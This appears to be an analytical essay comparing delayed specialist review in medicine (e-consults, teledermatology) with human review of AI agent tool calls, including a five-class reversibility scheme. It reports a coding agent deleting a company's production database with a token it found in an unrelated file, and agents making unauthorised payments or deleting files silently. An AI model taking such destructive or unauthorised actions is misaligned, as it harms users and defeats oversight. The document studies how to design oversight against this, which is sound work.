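# Which AI actions can safely wait for delayed human review

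## Delayed review in clinics and in AI agents

Delayed human review is a check that a person makes hours or days after someone else, or a piece of software, proposes a decision. Medicine has used it for years. A family doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, the specialist answers the next day from the written record, and the two may never speak. Organisations that run AI agents now need something similar, because the agents work through nights and weekends, when the people responsible for them are mostly off work.

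An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's supplier accounts. At six on a Friday evening, it proposes to pay a €40,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have changed since the last payment. The employee who reviews such payments is back at nine on Monday, 63 hours later. The agent could wait for her, pay now and have her check the payment on Monday, or have someone call the finance manager that evening. If the new details belong to a fraudster, the company may lose the money for good by paying now, but if they are genuine and the supplier ships only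 on payment, waiting means missing a weekend of deliveries.

Software can delay the payment because the model inside an agent does not carry out its own actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use one, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and arguments (here the amount and the account number). The developer's own program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

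A person can review an AI agent's action after the agent requests it and before the software carries it out. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program from a maker of workflow software, runs actions that are not risky immediately. A risky action can wait for approval for hours, days or indefinitely, and the program cancels it if the reviewer rejects it or the time limit passes. Holding a payment from Friday to Monday is therefore technically easy. But some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished before the developer's program sees the request, so there is usually no chance to review them first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rightly points out that if an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control over the action.

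### From question to treatment

An e-consult is a written question from a primary-care clinician that a specialist answers later from the record, without seeing the patient. In the Champlain BASE service in Eastern Ontario, the clinician (a physician or nurse practitioner) fills in a short form, picks a specialty and attaches any helpful blood results or images. The service assigns the case to a specialist, who is supposed to answer within a week. The two can exchange messages until the clinician closes the case.

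Fung, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Questions Asked by Long-Term Care Providers Through eConsult*, describe one such question about a care-home resident with dementia and a history of depression. Staff had noticed that the resident was walking less and less steadily. The clinician feared a fall and asked a geriatrician how to adjust the resident's medication, including how to taper the psychiatric drugs. Three hours later, the geriatrician suggested a lower dose of one drug for seven days, while staff watched for changes in mood or behaviour, and added that the unsteadiness might come from the dementia itself. The geriatrician only advised, and prescribing remained up to the clinician. The resident stayed in the home and was still unsteady during the wait, but the decline had been gradual, so three more hours added little risk.

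Other exchanges take longer, sometimes because the clinician who asked is slow to reply. In another case described by Fung and colleagues, a clinician asked a urologist how to stop a resident's catheter from blocking. The urologist replied the next day with detailed advice and some questions. The clinician took three days to answer them and ask whether to try a larger catheter, and the urologist agreed within the hour. The review delay, the time from when someone proposes an action until the reviewer's decision takes effect, was about four days, of which reading and writing can have taken only a small part.

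In store-and-forward teledermatology, a clinician takes and stores photographs of the skin, and a dermatologist reads them later. Jones and Oakley (2023), in *Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023*, contrast it with live video, where both sides must be present at once. Lenardis, Solomon and Leung (2014), in *Store-and-forward teledermatology*, describe a simple example. A man with no fixed address and no telephone had a mole that had grown and darkened. His family doctor photographed it and wrote a brief note, an administrative assistant entered everything into the provincial telemedicine portal, and the dermatologist replied that the mole was benign. Nobody treated the mole during the wait, and it needed no treatment.

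*Factors Contributing to Diagnostic Discordance Between Store-and-Forward Teledermatology Consultations and In-Person Visits* (Lee and Stavert, 2021) describes a messier case. A 26-year-old man had had a round pink patch on his left cheek for three days. The referring clinician prescribed clotrimazole, an antifungal cream, and sent a single photograph that showed only part of the face. The teledermatologist listed several possibilities, including impetigo (a bacterial infection) and ringworm, and advised the clinician to take a bacterial culture and continue the cream. If the patient could not return for the culture, the clinician was to start an antibiotic without it. The rash spread, and the patient reported it. When a dermatologist saw him in person a week later, new spots had appeared along the strip of skin supplied by a single nerve, a pattern typical of shingles, which the teledermatologist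 had not listed. The patient took acyclovir, an antiviral drug, and recovered.

### Hold, act first, immediate review

These cases mix three arrangements. In a hold, the action waits until a human has reviewed it. In acting first, the action happens at once and a human reviews it afterwards. In immediate review, the action also waits, but only for minutes, because a person is called to decide right away. Each immediate review demands more of staff, since somebody has to be on call and drop other work.

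*Uses of Mobile Device Digital Photography of Dermatologic Conditions in Primary Care* (Pecina, Wyatt and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone app at the Mayo Clinic that puts a picture of the skin into the patient's record within minutes. The clinician can use the photograph to order an e-consult and wait, or page the dermatologist on call and discuss the case by phone, sometimes with the patient still present. Some clinicians wrote in their notes that they had taken the picture so that they could ask a dermatologist if their first treatment failed. This is a loose form of acting before review, because the review happens only if something visibly goes wrong.

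In an e-consult, the clinician mostly holds a proposed treatment or dose change until the specialist answers, but rarely holds everything. The man with the rash was already using an antifungal cream when the teledermatologist opened the photograph, so his clinician had acted on that treatment before the review. The antibiotic came with an instruction for what to do if the check never took place. Counting the whole consultation as "held" would obscure both details.

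The same division works for the Friday invoice. The agent can prepare the transfer and ask the supplier's known contact to confirm the new bank details, but it waits for review before sending the money. Which steps can safely go ahead before review depends on their reversibility, meaning how fully their effects can be undone, by whom, and with how much effort or money. Choosing among the arrangements then means weighing the harm from waiting, the harm from a wrong action and the reviewer's time.

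Writers on AI oversight often use different terms for this. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between a human in the loop, whose contribution the process needs to produce anything, and a human on the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct it. A hold puts the reviewer in the loop, while letting the agent act before review puts the reviewer on the loop, an arrangement they call asynchronous oversight. They also argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. On that view, a hold is only as useful as the reviewer is attentive, which seems right.

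### How to read the clinical figures

Teledermatology studies usually measure the quality of that attention by sensitivity and predictive values. Suppose a dermatologist reads photographs of 1,000 skin lesions, 50 of which are cancers.

| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist flags the lesion | 45 | 150 | 195 |
| Dermatologist clears the lesion | 5 | 800 | 805 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

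Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the dermatologist flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The equivalent for an AI agent's reviewer is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer recognises as wrong. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, here 800 of 805, or 99.4%.

When cancer is rare, the negative predictive value can be high even if the review is poor. A dermatologist who cleared all 1,000 lesions without looking at the photographs would have a sensitivity of zero but a negative predictive value of 95%. The value also depends on how common cancer is. If 200 of the 1,000 lesions were cancers and the dermatologist were just as skilled, the negative predictive value would fall to about 97%, and the share of cancers among the cleared lesions would rise from 0.6% to 2.9%. A negative predictive value from one clinic is therefore a poor guide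 to another clinic with a different mix of patients, and an even poorer guide to a queue of payments. Sensitivity is somewhat more likely to hold across settings, provided the cases are about as hard to judge.

Both measures also require knowing the correct answer. For skin cancer, this ideally comes from a biopsy, but Jones and Oakley point out that tissue results usually exist only for the most suspicious lesions, and that the judgement of a dermatologist who saw the patient in person is often used instead.

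Studies of harm often find none, but a service that reports no harm in 300 e-consults has not shown that the risk is zero. By the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that is 1%. If each case carries a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So if the true rate were 1%, about one in twenty sets of 300 cases would still show no harm.

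*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. When a study reports zero events, it also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The thoroughness of the search matters more than the arithmetic, because if nobody telephoned the 300 patients afterwards, the zero may only mean that no one complained.

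### Where an agent is unlike a clinic

Agents act far more often than clinicians send e-consults. A clinician who sends one has already seen the patient and decided that the question deserves a specialist, so the reviewer sees only cases that a professional has selected. An agent's reviewer has no such help unless someone writes a deferral rule, which determines which actions go to a human and whether the agent waits for review or acts first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. At one minute per call, an agent that makes 2,000 tool calls a day would need 33 hours of human reading daily. The same limit on the rate of harm is also less reassuring at higher volume. An upper limit of 1% means at most two or three patients harmed a year in a clinic that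 sends five e-consults a week, but up to 20 harmful actions a day for that agent.

Copies of one model can repeat the same error. If ten copies receive the same misleading invoice, they will quite likely all pay it. Doctors share blind spots too, since they learn from the same textbooks, but ten dermatologists looking at one photograph will disagree on some points. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that agents built on the same model tend to be right or wrong together, more so than agents built on different models. Using different models may not fully solve this, because models that share components are also more likely to give correlated outputs, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses.

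Shared errors particularly undermine the rule of three, which assumes independent cases. Suppose an agent has made 300 correct payments, all to domestic suppliers. The record supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for domestic payments, but it provides almost no evidence about the first foreign payment, which every copy of the agent may get wrong in the same way. Once a reviewer has found such an error, however, she can search the log for other instances and stop all the copies at once, which no one can do with a misconception that doctors share.

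The two fields also differ in where the harm comes from. In medicine it usually comes from leaving a disease untreated. *Evaluation of BASE eConsult Manitoba* notes that long waits for specialist care can delay diagnosis and let a condition get worse. With agents, the harm often comes from the action itself. Mitchell and colleagues collect examples of agents that edit or delete files without telling the user, make unauthorised payments and expose private data. Holding any of those actions over a weekend would have prevented the damage, whereas holding a melanoma case over a weekend gives the disease two more days to progress.

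There are exceptions in both clinics and AI agents. A wrong drug harms through the action, and an agent that could shut out an intruder does harm by waiting. Still, the usual direction of harm determines how far the clinical evidence applies to agents. Researchers who count patients harmed during or after an e-consult are mostly measuring harm from waiting and from what the specialist missed. Those counts are relevant to the supplier who will not ship until the money arrives, but they are of little use in estimating the chance of getting €40,000 back from a fraudster on Monday morning.

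## What e-consult services let wait, and what harm followed

E-consult services do much of their sorting before a specialist reads anything. The Champlain BASE service takes questions it calls "elective". It added more children's specialties in 2014, and clinicians could ask about any patient under 18 whose condition did not need acute care (Lai, Liddy and colleagues, 2018, *The impact of electronic consultation on a Canadian tertiary care pediatric specialty*). The median reply took 0.9 days, within the service's one-week limit. The slowest took 27 days, and Lai and colleagues attribute the long delays to early absences that nobody covered.

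A 27-day wait does little harm to a child with flat feet but could kill one with meningitis. So "elective" is already a deferral rule. Under it, the clinician who has examined the patient sorts questions by urgency, meaning how fast the harm from not acting grows while an action waits.

*Electronic Consultations to Improve the Primary Care-Specialty Care Interface for Cardiology* (Olayiwola, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in Connecticut health centres in which one group of clinicians sent their cardiology referrals as e-consults unless the case was urgent or the patient already had a cardiologist. The clinicians decided what counted as urgent, according to *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Cardiology eConsults for Medicaid Patients* (2018), which covers the same trial. Of their 229 referrals, 109 (almost half) bypassed the e-consult, 23 because they were urgent and 86 because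 the patient had a cardiologist.

In some e-consult services, the clinician chooses between an e-consult and an ordinary referral. In others, every referral starts as an e-consult and the specialist decides who needs a visit. *The Use of Electronic Consultations in Outpatient Surgery Clinics* (Payne, Kevric and colleagues, 2022) calls these optional-pathway and single-pathway services. *Evaluating diverse electronic consultation programs with a common framework* compares four systems. Where e-consults were optional, between 37% and 82% of them made a visit unnecessary, compared with about 23% where they were not. Clinicians with a choice evidently pick the questions that a specialist can answer in writing.

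The cardiology service in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, has used a single pathway for primary-care referrals since 2013. *Universal electronic consultation (e-consultation) program of a cardiology service* (Rey-Aldana, Cinza-Sanjurjo and colleagues, 2022) found that 21% of the service's e-consult patients needed no visit. The cardiologist decides which patients need one, and now has written criteria to work from. *Advanced electronic consultation between primary care and cardiology* (Sánchez Castro, Virgos Lamela and colleagues, 2025) sets out these criteria, and a few are below.

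| Complaint | Cardiologist may settle it from the record | Patient needs a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Fainting | Occasional, with no sign of a cardiac cause | Pattern suggests a cardiac cause |
| Slow heartbeat | No symptoms | Symptoms |
| Breathlessness | Clearly not from the heart | Possibly from the heart, though an ultrasound in primary care may come first |

The same complaint appears on both sides, so its name alone doesn't tell anyone whether it can wait.

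### What happened to the patients

Researchers have mostly measured the speed and convenience of e-consults. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies of access and avoided referrals, only two of them randomised, and graded the evidence low or very low. Newer studies measure similar outcomes. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, a Dutch study of 2,183 e-consults, counts referrals avoided and referrals added. *The Utilization of Electronic Consultations (eConsults) to Address Emerging Questions*, on long COVID in Ontario, relies on questionnaires that the requesting clinicians completed for 268 of 275 cases. A clinician who has just read the answer can judge whether it was useful, but cannot yet know how the patient will fare. Payne and colleagues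 found 33 studies of surgical e-consults, of which four reported any safety outcome and none had adverse events as its main outcome.

In *A cohort study of a general surgery electronic consultation system*, Ulloa, Russell and colleagues (2017) followed patients at San Francisco's public hospital, where all referrals to general surgery start as e-consults and a single reviewer from the surgical team decides who gets an appointment. The researchers selected 150 requests from 2014, 50 at random from each of three groups (hernias, gallbladder disease and anorectal problems). They then searched the hospital's records up to the end of 2015 for unplanned care (urgent or emergency visits, admissions and operations). The reviewer gave 114 patients an appointment. Of the other 36, four needed urgent or emergency care for the problem in the e-consult, and the hospital admitted two of them.

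Three of the four patients fell ill before they had finished tests that the reviewer had asked for, which Ulloa and colleagues call potential harm from the e-consult system. The fourth went to the emergency department on the day his clinician sent the request, too soon for a delay in review to have made a difference. Payne and colleagues infer from the same cases that nobody did worse for being managed remotely, because the two admitted patients were already due for more tests before a visit. That seems too generous, since the reviewer had asked for those tests before offering an appointment and the patients got worse in the meantime. Ulloa and colleagues concede that, given the clinic's waiting list, a visit might also have come too late to help these patients.

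The 36 patients are also a mixed group. The reviewer sent nine to another specialty and asked for more tests on 11. Another 15 stayed with their primary-care clinician, either to try treatment without surgery or because they did not need a surgeon. In the remaining case, the clinician never finished the exchange. The case descriptions suggest that the three patients who fell ill during testing all came from the 11. If so, the rate in that group was 27% (95% interval 6% to 61%), while the 15 who stayed in primary care had at most one emergency between them. Eleven patients are far too few to establish a rate, but these cases suggest that the risky period came after the reviewer had replied and before anyone had made a final decision. Review delay includes that period, so a review is still unfinished if the reviewer answers within a day but asks for a scan.

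*Electronic Consultations in a Community Neurology Practice* (Seven, Truitt and colleagues, 2024) used a wider definition of harm. The study covered all 302 e-consults that a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota completed between May 2018 and June 2019. It counted as potential harm any adverse event related to the same problem that occurred after the e-consult and before the patient saw a neurologist in person. These events included emergency visits, as well as seizures or new neurological deficits that an earlier in-person visit might have prevented. Ten patients (3.3%) met the definition. Six had gone to the emergency department with migraine. The other four were diagnosed or treated late. Three of them had myelopathy (damage to the spinal cord), and one had another seizure. The study has no comparison group, and Seven and colleagues say it is unclear how many of these events an earlier visit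 would have prevented.

The three myelopathy cases went wrong in different ways. One patient had persistent limb symptoms without a clear diagnosis, and the neurologist deferred to the referring clinician's view that an e-consult was enough. In the second case, weakness in the abdominal wall looked like an effect of shingles, but a mass was pressing on the spinal cord. The third patient had cancer, and the neurologist recommended an important test but relied on the referring clinician to order it. Neurologists in the practice routinely relied on referring clinicians in this way. They recommended tests in 58 e-consults, and patients completed all the recommended tests in only 46 of them.

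Other studies report less harm. *Cardiology electronic consultations* covers a random sample of 500 e-consults from 2013 to 2017, mostly about medication, fitness for surgery, images or abnormal test results. Over six months, 2.2% of the patients went into hospital, none of them for a reason directly related to the question. That finding depends heavily on how "directly related" is judged. If a clinician asks whether a patient is fit for a knee operation, the cardiologist says yes, and the patient has a heart attack three months after surgery, two careful readers of the record could easily disagree about whether the admission was directly related to the question.

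Payne and colleagues describe three more surgical studies with safety outcomes. One found no deaths or admissions among 54 vascular patients over 90 days. Another followed 1,013 very-low-risk gynaecology patients for two years. Within six months, 147 needed a new referral because the problem had persisted, but none died and none had a cancer that explained the original complaint. The third found five-year mortality no different from the general population's. That comparison is loose because people whose clinicians consult a surgeon differ from the public in many ways.

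In Santiago, Sánchez Castro and colleagues followed 195 patients for an average of 19 months. A cardiologist had discharged them without a visit after looking at a heart ultrasound recorded in primary care or at heart tracings the patient had made at home. Three went to an emergency department for unrelated reasons, two were hospitalized with cardiovascular problems, and none died of cardiovascular causes. But the service had settled 651 cases without a visit, and the safety figures leave out the other 456 patients, whom cardiologists discharged without any further tests and who therefore depended most on the written question being right.

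The table gives 95% intervals for the main counts. For four events in 36 patients, the lower limit is the event rate at which four or more events would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For counts of zero, the upper limit is three divided by the sample size (the rule of three).

| Study | Patients | Events | Rate | 95% interval |
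|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulloa and colleagues | 36 without an appointment | 4 urgent or emergency visits | 11% | 3% to 26% |
| Seven and colleagues | 302 | 10 with potential harm | 3.3% | 1.6% to 6.0% |
| Sánchez Castro and colleagues | 195 discharged after extra tests | 2 cardiovascular admissions | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| *Cardiology electronic consultations* | 500 | 0 directly related admissions | 0% | up to 0.6% |
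| Vascular study in Payne and colleagues | 54 | 0 deaths or admissions | 0% | up to 5.6% |
| Gynaecology study in Payne and colleagues | 1,013 at very low risk | 0 deaths | 0% | up to 0.3% |

The vascular result is compatible with a death or admission in one in every 18 patients, a rate few people would call safe. The gynaecology result is much more precise, but it applies only to women whom clinicians had already judged to be at very low risk. The rows also measure different harms. In Minnesota, a migraine that sends someone to the emergency department counts as harm, while the gynaecology row counts only deaths.

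### Easy cases

Someone had judged that each patient in that table did not need a visit, at least for the time being. Payne and colleagues object that clinicians send low-risk patients to e-consults and high-risk patients to a clinic, so the safety data are little guide to what would happen with sicker or more complicated patients.

In the Connecticut trial, among patients whose clinicians could use e-consults, 3 of the 120 who got one (2.5%) went into hospital with possible heart trouble over the next six months, compared with 7 of the 109 who bypassed it (6.4%). With so few events, the gap could be due to chance. But it is also what we would expect if clinicians were keeping patients they were worried about out of the queue, in which case a study of the 120 alone would have made e-consults look safer than they were.

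Studies also lose track of some patients. Ulloa and colleagues could not see emergency visits to other hospitals, and Payne and colleagues found no study that included complications treated by another health service. Some e-consults are lost before any specialist reads them, and a count of completed e-consults leaves them out.

England may soon give general practitioners (GPs) less choice about when to use its national e-consult service, called advice and guidance, which is for patients on elective pathways. BJGP Life's *Episode 247* (2026) describes a proposed GP contract that would expand the service's use or make it compulsory. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, had already heard enough concerns about the service to publish its *Interim report* (2026) in August. The report recommended a rapid evaluation to protect patients, according to Healthcare Today's *Reevaluation of NHS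 advice and guidance services needed* (2026). Official incident counts may not be enough to judge the service's safety. In *Advice & Guidance and Patient Safety*, a podcast from Wessex LMCs, which represents GPs, one of the investigators discusses why national data may not fully reflect what GPs experience. If the service becomes compulsory, harm rates from places where clinicians chose their cases will be a poor guide to its harm rate.

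Leaving the choice to patients has its own risks. *Patients' Use of e-Consultations as an Alternative to Other General Practitioner Services* is a survey about a different kind of service, in which patients write to their own GP. The norm for a reply was five days, but patients used the service for new problems and for problems that worried them, often enough for the survey to raise concerns about patient safety.

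### The wait for an appointment

Defenders of e-consults can fairly reply that patients who don't get one usually wait much longer. Lai and colleagues found a median wait of one day for an e-consult and 132 days for an appointment across nine children's specialties in Ottawa. *Association of eConsult Implementation With Access to Specialist Care* reports that the mean wait for an appointment in a large urban health system was 61 days before the system adopted e-consults and 54 days afterwards. In both periods, only about 38% of referrals led to a specialist visit within 90 days.

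People also come to harm during those waits. In San Francisco, 4 of the 114 patients with an appointment (3.5%) needed emergency care before it, and all four had surgery. Among patients without an appointment, 11% needed emergency care. This comparison is biased against e-consults, because the researchers followed patients without an appointment for at least a year and the others only until their appointment. Even ignoring this difference in follow-up, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

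The Connecticut trial makes a fairer comparison because Olayiwola and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups and included patients who bypassed the e-consult in their results.

| Within six months | Clinicians with e-consults (229 patients) | Ordinary referral (361 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits with possible heart symptoms | 4 (1.7%) | 21 (5.8%) |
| Hospital admissions for possible heart trouble | 10 (4.4%) | 19 (5.3%) |
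| Deaths from any cause | 0 | 1 |

Six of the 21 emergency visits in the ordinary group happened while the patient was still waiting to see the cardiologist. *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Cardiology eConsults for Medicaid Patients* reports that 35 of 235 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, never saw the cardiologist. However, a larger share of referrals in the ordinary group were urgent initially (19% against 10%), and Olayiwola and colleagues did not design the trial to detect adverse events. The trial gives no sign that e-consults made patients less safe, and weak evidence that they prevented some emergencies.

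The Santiago study is far larger but has a weaker design. Rey-Aldana and colleagues compared 29,321 patients who started with an e-consult from 2013 onwards with 18,056 who had gone straight to a visit in the three years before. The median wait fell from 33 days to 7, and deaths within a year fell from 3.9% to 2.5%. But the earlier group took in referrals from hospital departments, including the emergency department, whereas the e-consult accepted referrals only from primary care. Heart failure was also more common in the earlier group. The researchers looked for a break in the trend when the service changed, which is a sensible method, but it cannot separate the effect of the e-consult from that of a simultaneous change in the mix of patients.

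The same study has one of the few large counts of people whom no cardiologist saw in person. Of those 6,262 patients, 3.0% died within a year, compared with 2.4% of the patients who had one visit. The unseen patients were younger on average and had less heart disease, so their records would suggest a lower death rate. The difference could have causes other than the missing visit. Patients had to survive until the appointment to count as seen, and cardiologists may not have asked people who were dying of something else to make the trip. The figures aren't adjusted for either possibility, so they don't show that a missing visit killed anyone, but they are a good reason for a service to keep track of the people it never sees.

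Easy cases probably don't explain the whole improvement. Sestayo's *Impact of a clinician-to-clinician electronic consultation in heart failure patients* reports on people who had already been hospitalized for heart failure. After e-consults began, their average wait fell from 55 days to 9, and their death rate fell by about 31%, a bigger improvement than in patients without an earlier admission. This is another before-and-after comparison, with the usual weaknesses, but faster answers seem to have helped these sick patients.

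The reply mostly succeeds for clinics but applies poorly to AI agents. An e-consult typically replaces a wait of weeks or months with one of days, so it can miss a few cases and still leave patients better off on the whole. An agent could usually act within seconds, so holding its action for review adds a delay that only stopping wrong actions can justify. The exception is an agent that takes over a slow human queue. If customers used to wait two weeks for a clerk to look at a refund, and an agent now prepares the refund at once for the clerk to approve the next day, the comparison with e-consults is reasonable.

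### Selecting before the wait

Referring clinicians can send urgent cases elsewhere instead of requesting an e-consult. This selection weakens the clinical studies as evidence, but it is also the part of these services that a rule-setter should copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them urgent, and that waiting harms 20% of the urgent patients and 0.5% of the others. If everyone waits, about 25 patients (2.5%) are harmed. If the referring clinicians recognise 90 of the urgent cases and send them elsewhere, 910 patients wait and six or seven of them (0.7%) are harmed, even though the specialist is no faster or more accurate. If the clinicians recognise only half of the urgent cases, 1.5% of those who wait are harmed.

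Anyone who cites a harm rate of 1% or 3% from an e-consult service as a reason to hold an agent's actions overnight is also relying on clinicians having sorted the cases first. Someone has to define which of the agent's actions can wait, as "elective" does for patients. For an agent that handles supplier accounts, a payment might wait overnight if it is not due for another three days, while a payment due before the next working morning, or any sign that an intruder has got into the accounts, goes to a person straight away. The Santiago criteria are probably a better model for this than a single word like "elective", which works in Ottawa because clinicians already share a rough idea of what an emergency looks like. A company can't assume that its agent and its finance team share such an idea.

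Even trained people make mistakes when deciding which cases need a visit. In the single-pathway services that Payne and colleagues reviewed, primary-care clinicians requested e-consults for patients they thought did not need a visit, but between 3% and 17% of these ended in one. The reviewer must therefore be able to take a case out of the queue. Seven and colleagues advise neurologists to begin every e-consult by asking whether the patient would do better with a visit, and not to feel bound by the referring clinician's choice of an e-consult.

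Cases also have to be sorted more than once. The three patients in San Francisco were presumably fit to wait when the reviewer first read about them, but they got worse while the tests were pending. An agent's action can also become urgent while it waits. If the reviewer asks on Monday for proof of a supplier's bank details and the supplier takes until Thursday to send it, a payment that was safe to hold on Monday may be overdue by Wednesday, so the software should check the deadline again each day. When a case does go wrong in the queue, the rule that let it wait needs correcting too. The Minnesota practice changed its rule after its review, and now offers every patient with chronic headache or migraine a face-to-face or video visit.

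## How far an agent's action can be undone

An agent can safely act before review only if someone can still undo a mistake when the reviewer finds it, and people often learn whether they can only after the damage is done. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms.

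*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production data. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the system when its login credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send a single command to Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, which Railway stored in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the desk and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway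 still could not say whether it could recover the data.

By 27 April, Railway had restored the PocketOS data that an AI agent had deleted, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API (the interface for software) had no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, *Postgres volume lost*, 2026). After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for API deletions as well.

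The undo window is the time during which someone can still undo an action. For the same deletion, it was either 48 hours or zero, depending on how the command reached Railway, so knowing that an action is a "delete" is not enough to classify it.

### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes. The classes assume that the call succeeds as requested, so they don't cover tools that malfunction.

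| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
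| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process has to help, or the effort is open-ended | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Exact restoration (R1) requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the actor that made the change can restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. In the PocketOS case a copy evidently existed, but only Railway's staff could restore it, so the deletion was R3 in hindsight. Similarly, a log of every change is not enough for R1 if the agent has no permission to reverse those changes.

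To classify an action, a rule-setter can work through these steps:

1. List everything a successful call changes, including messages it sends and other software it sets off.
2. If nothing changes, the action is R0.
3. If it discloses something to an outsider, or destroys something that nobody can recover or make good, it is R4.
4. If it changes access rights, credentials or the availability of a service, it is at least R3.
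5. For any other change, check the three conditions. If all hold, the action is R1.
6. If they don't, look for a remedy. A known remedy at an accepted, limited cost makes the action R2, and one that needs a person or open-ended effort makes it R3.
7. If the action has several effects, use the worst. If nobody knows what it does, treat it as R4.

The same tool can need different classes for different inputs. A database tool can both read records and erase them, so by default Waghmare and Sufi classify it by its broadest effect, and they lower the class only for narrowly defined harmless requests. Checking for dangerous words is not enough, because a command that begins with SELECT, the usual start of a read, can still call a function that changes data.

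### Testing the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. They labelled 62.1% R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. More than half of the tools that change anything (115 of 203) are in R4. These are shares of the available tools, and agents mostly use the harmless ones; Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible.

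Tools can also carry their own annotations, such as that they only read data or that they may destroy it. Of 481 tools with comparable annotations, the annotations put 118 (24.5%) in a different class from the one Waghmare and Sufi had assigned. If a company required approval for R2 and above, relying on the annotations would let 20 tools run without the approval required under Waghmare and Sufi's labels and send another 41 to a reviewer unnecessarily. The annotations cannot express compensation, so they put every R2 tool among the 481 in the wrong class.

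The labels themselves are drafts, written with AI help, and they did not survive review well. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of AI suggestions, and matched the draft label on 75. Sixty-seven of the other ratings were higher and only six lower. The disagreement was almost all in the middle classes:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class in review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
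| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Tools from the middle class make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools raises the agreement from 51% to about 74%. But the reviewer was a co-author who approved suggestions in batches, not an independent judge. The reviewer also rejected 30 of the 31 R1 labels, which would allow an agent to change things without asking, so a company should test an R1 label before relying on it.

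Testing whether an action can be undone means making the change, undoing it and comparing the result with the original. In Git, which stores versions of files, the documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases, but it lost the record of the merge when the change completed a merge of two versions. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software around the tool. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the text and Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

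The classes did not save the reviewer any work either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, containing 8,761 tool calls. A rule based on the classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required it before every write. Almost every write in those runs needed approval under either rule. The class-based rule did better on attacks, stopping the harmful action in 29 of 29 runs compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. Sorting actions will save time only if someone moves more of them into R1.

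### Newer work in the way

Suppose an agent wrongly edits a shared document at ten o'clock, and a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven. At noon a reviewer spots the mistake and restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, which also removes the colleague's paragraph.

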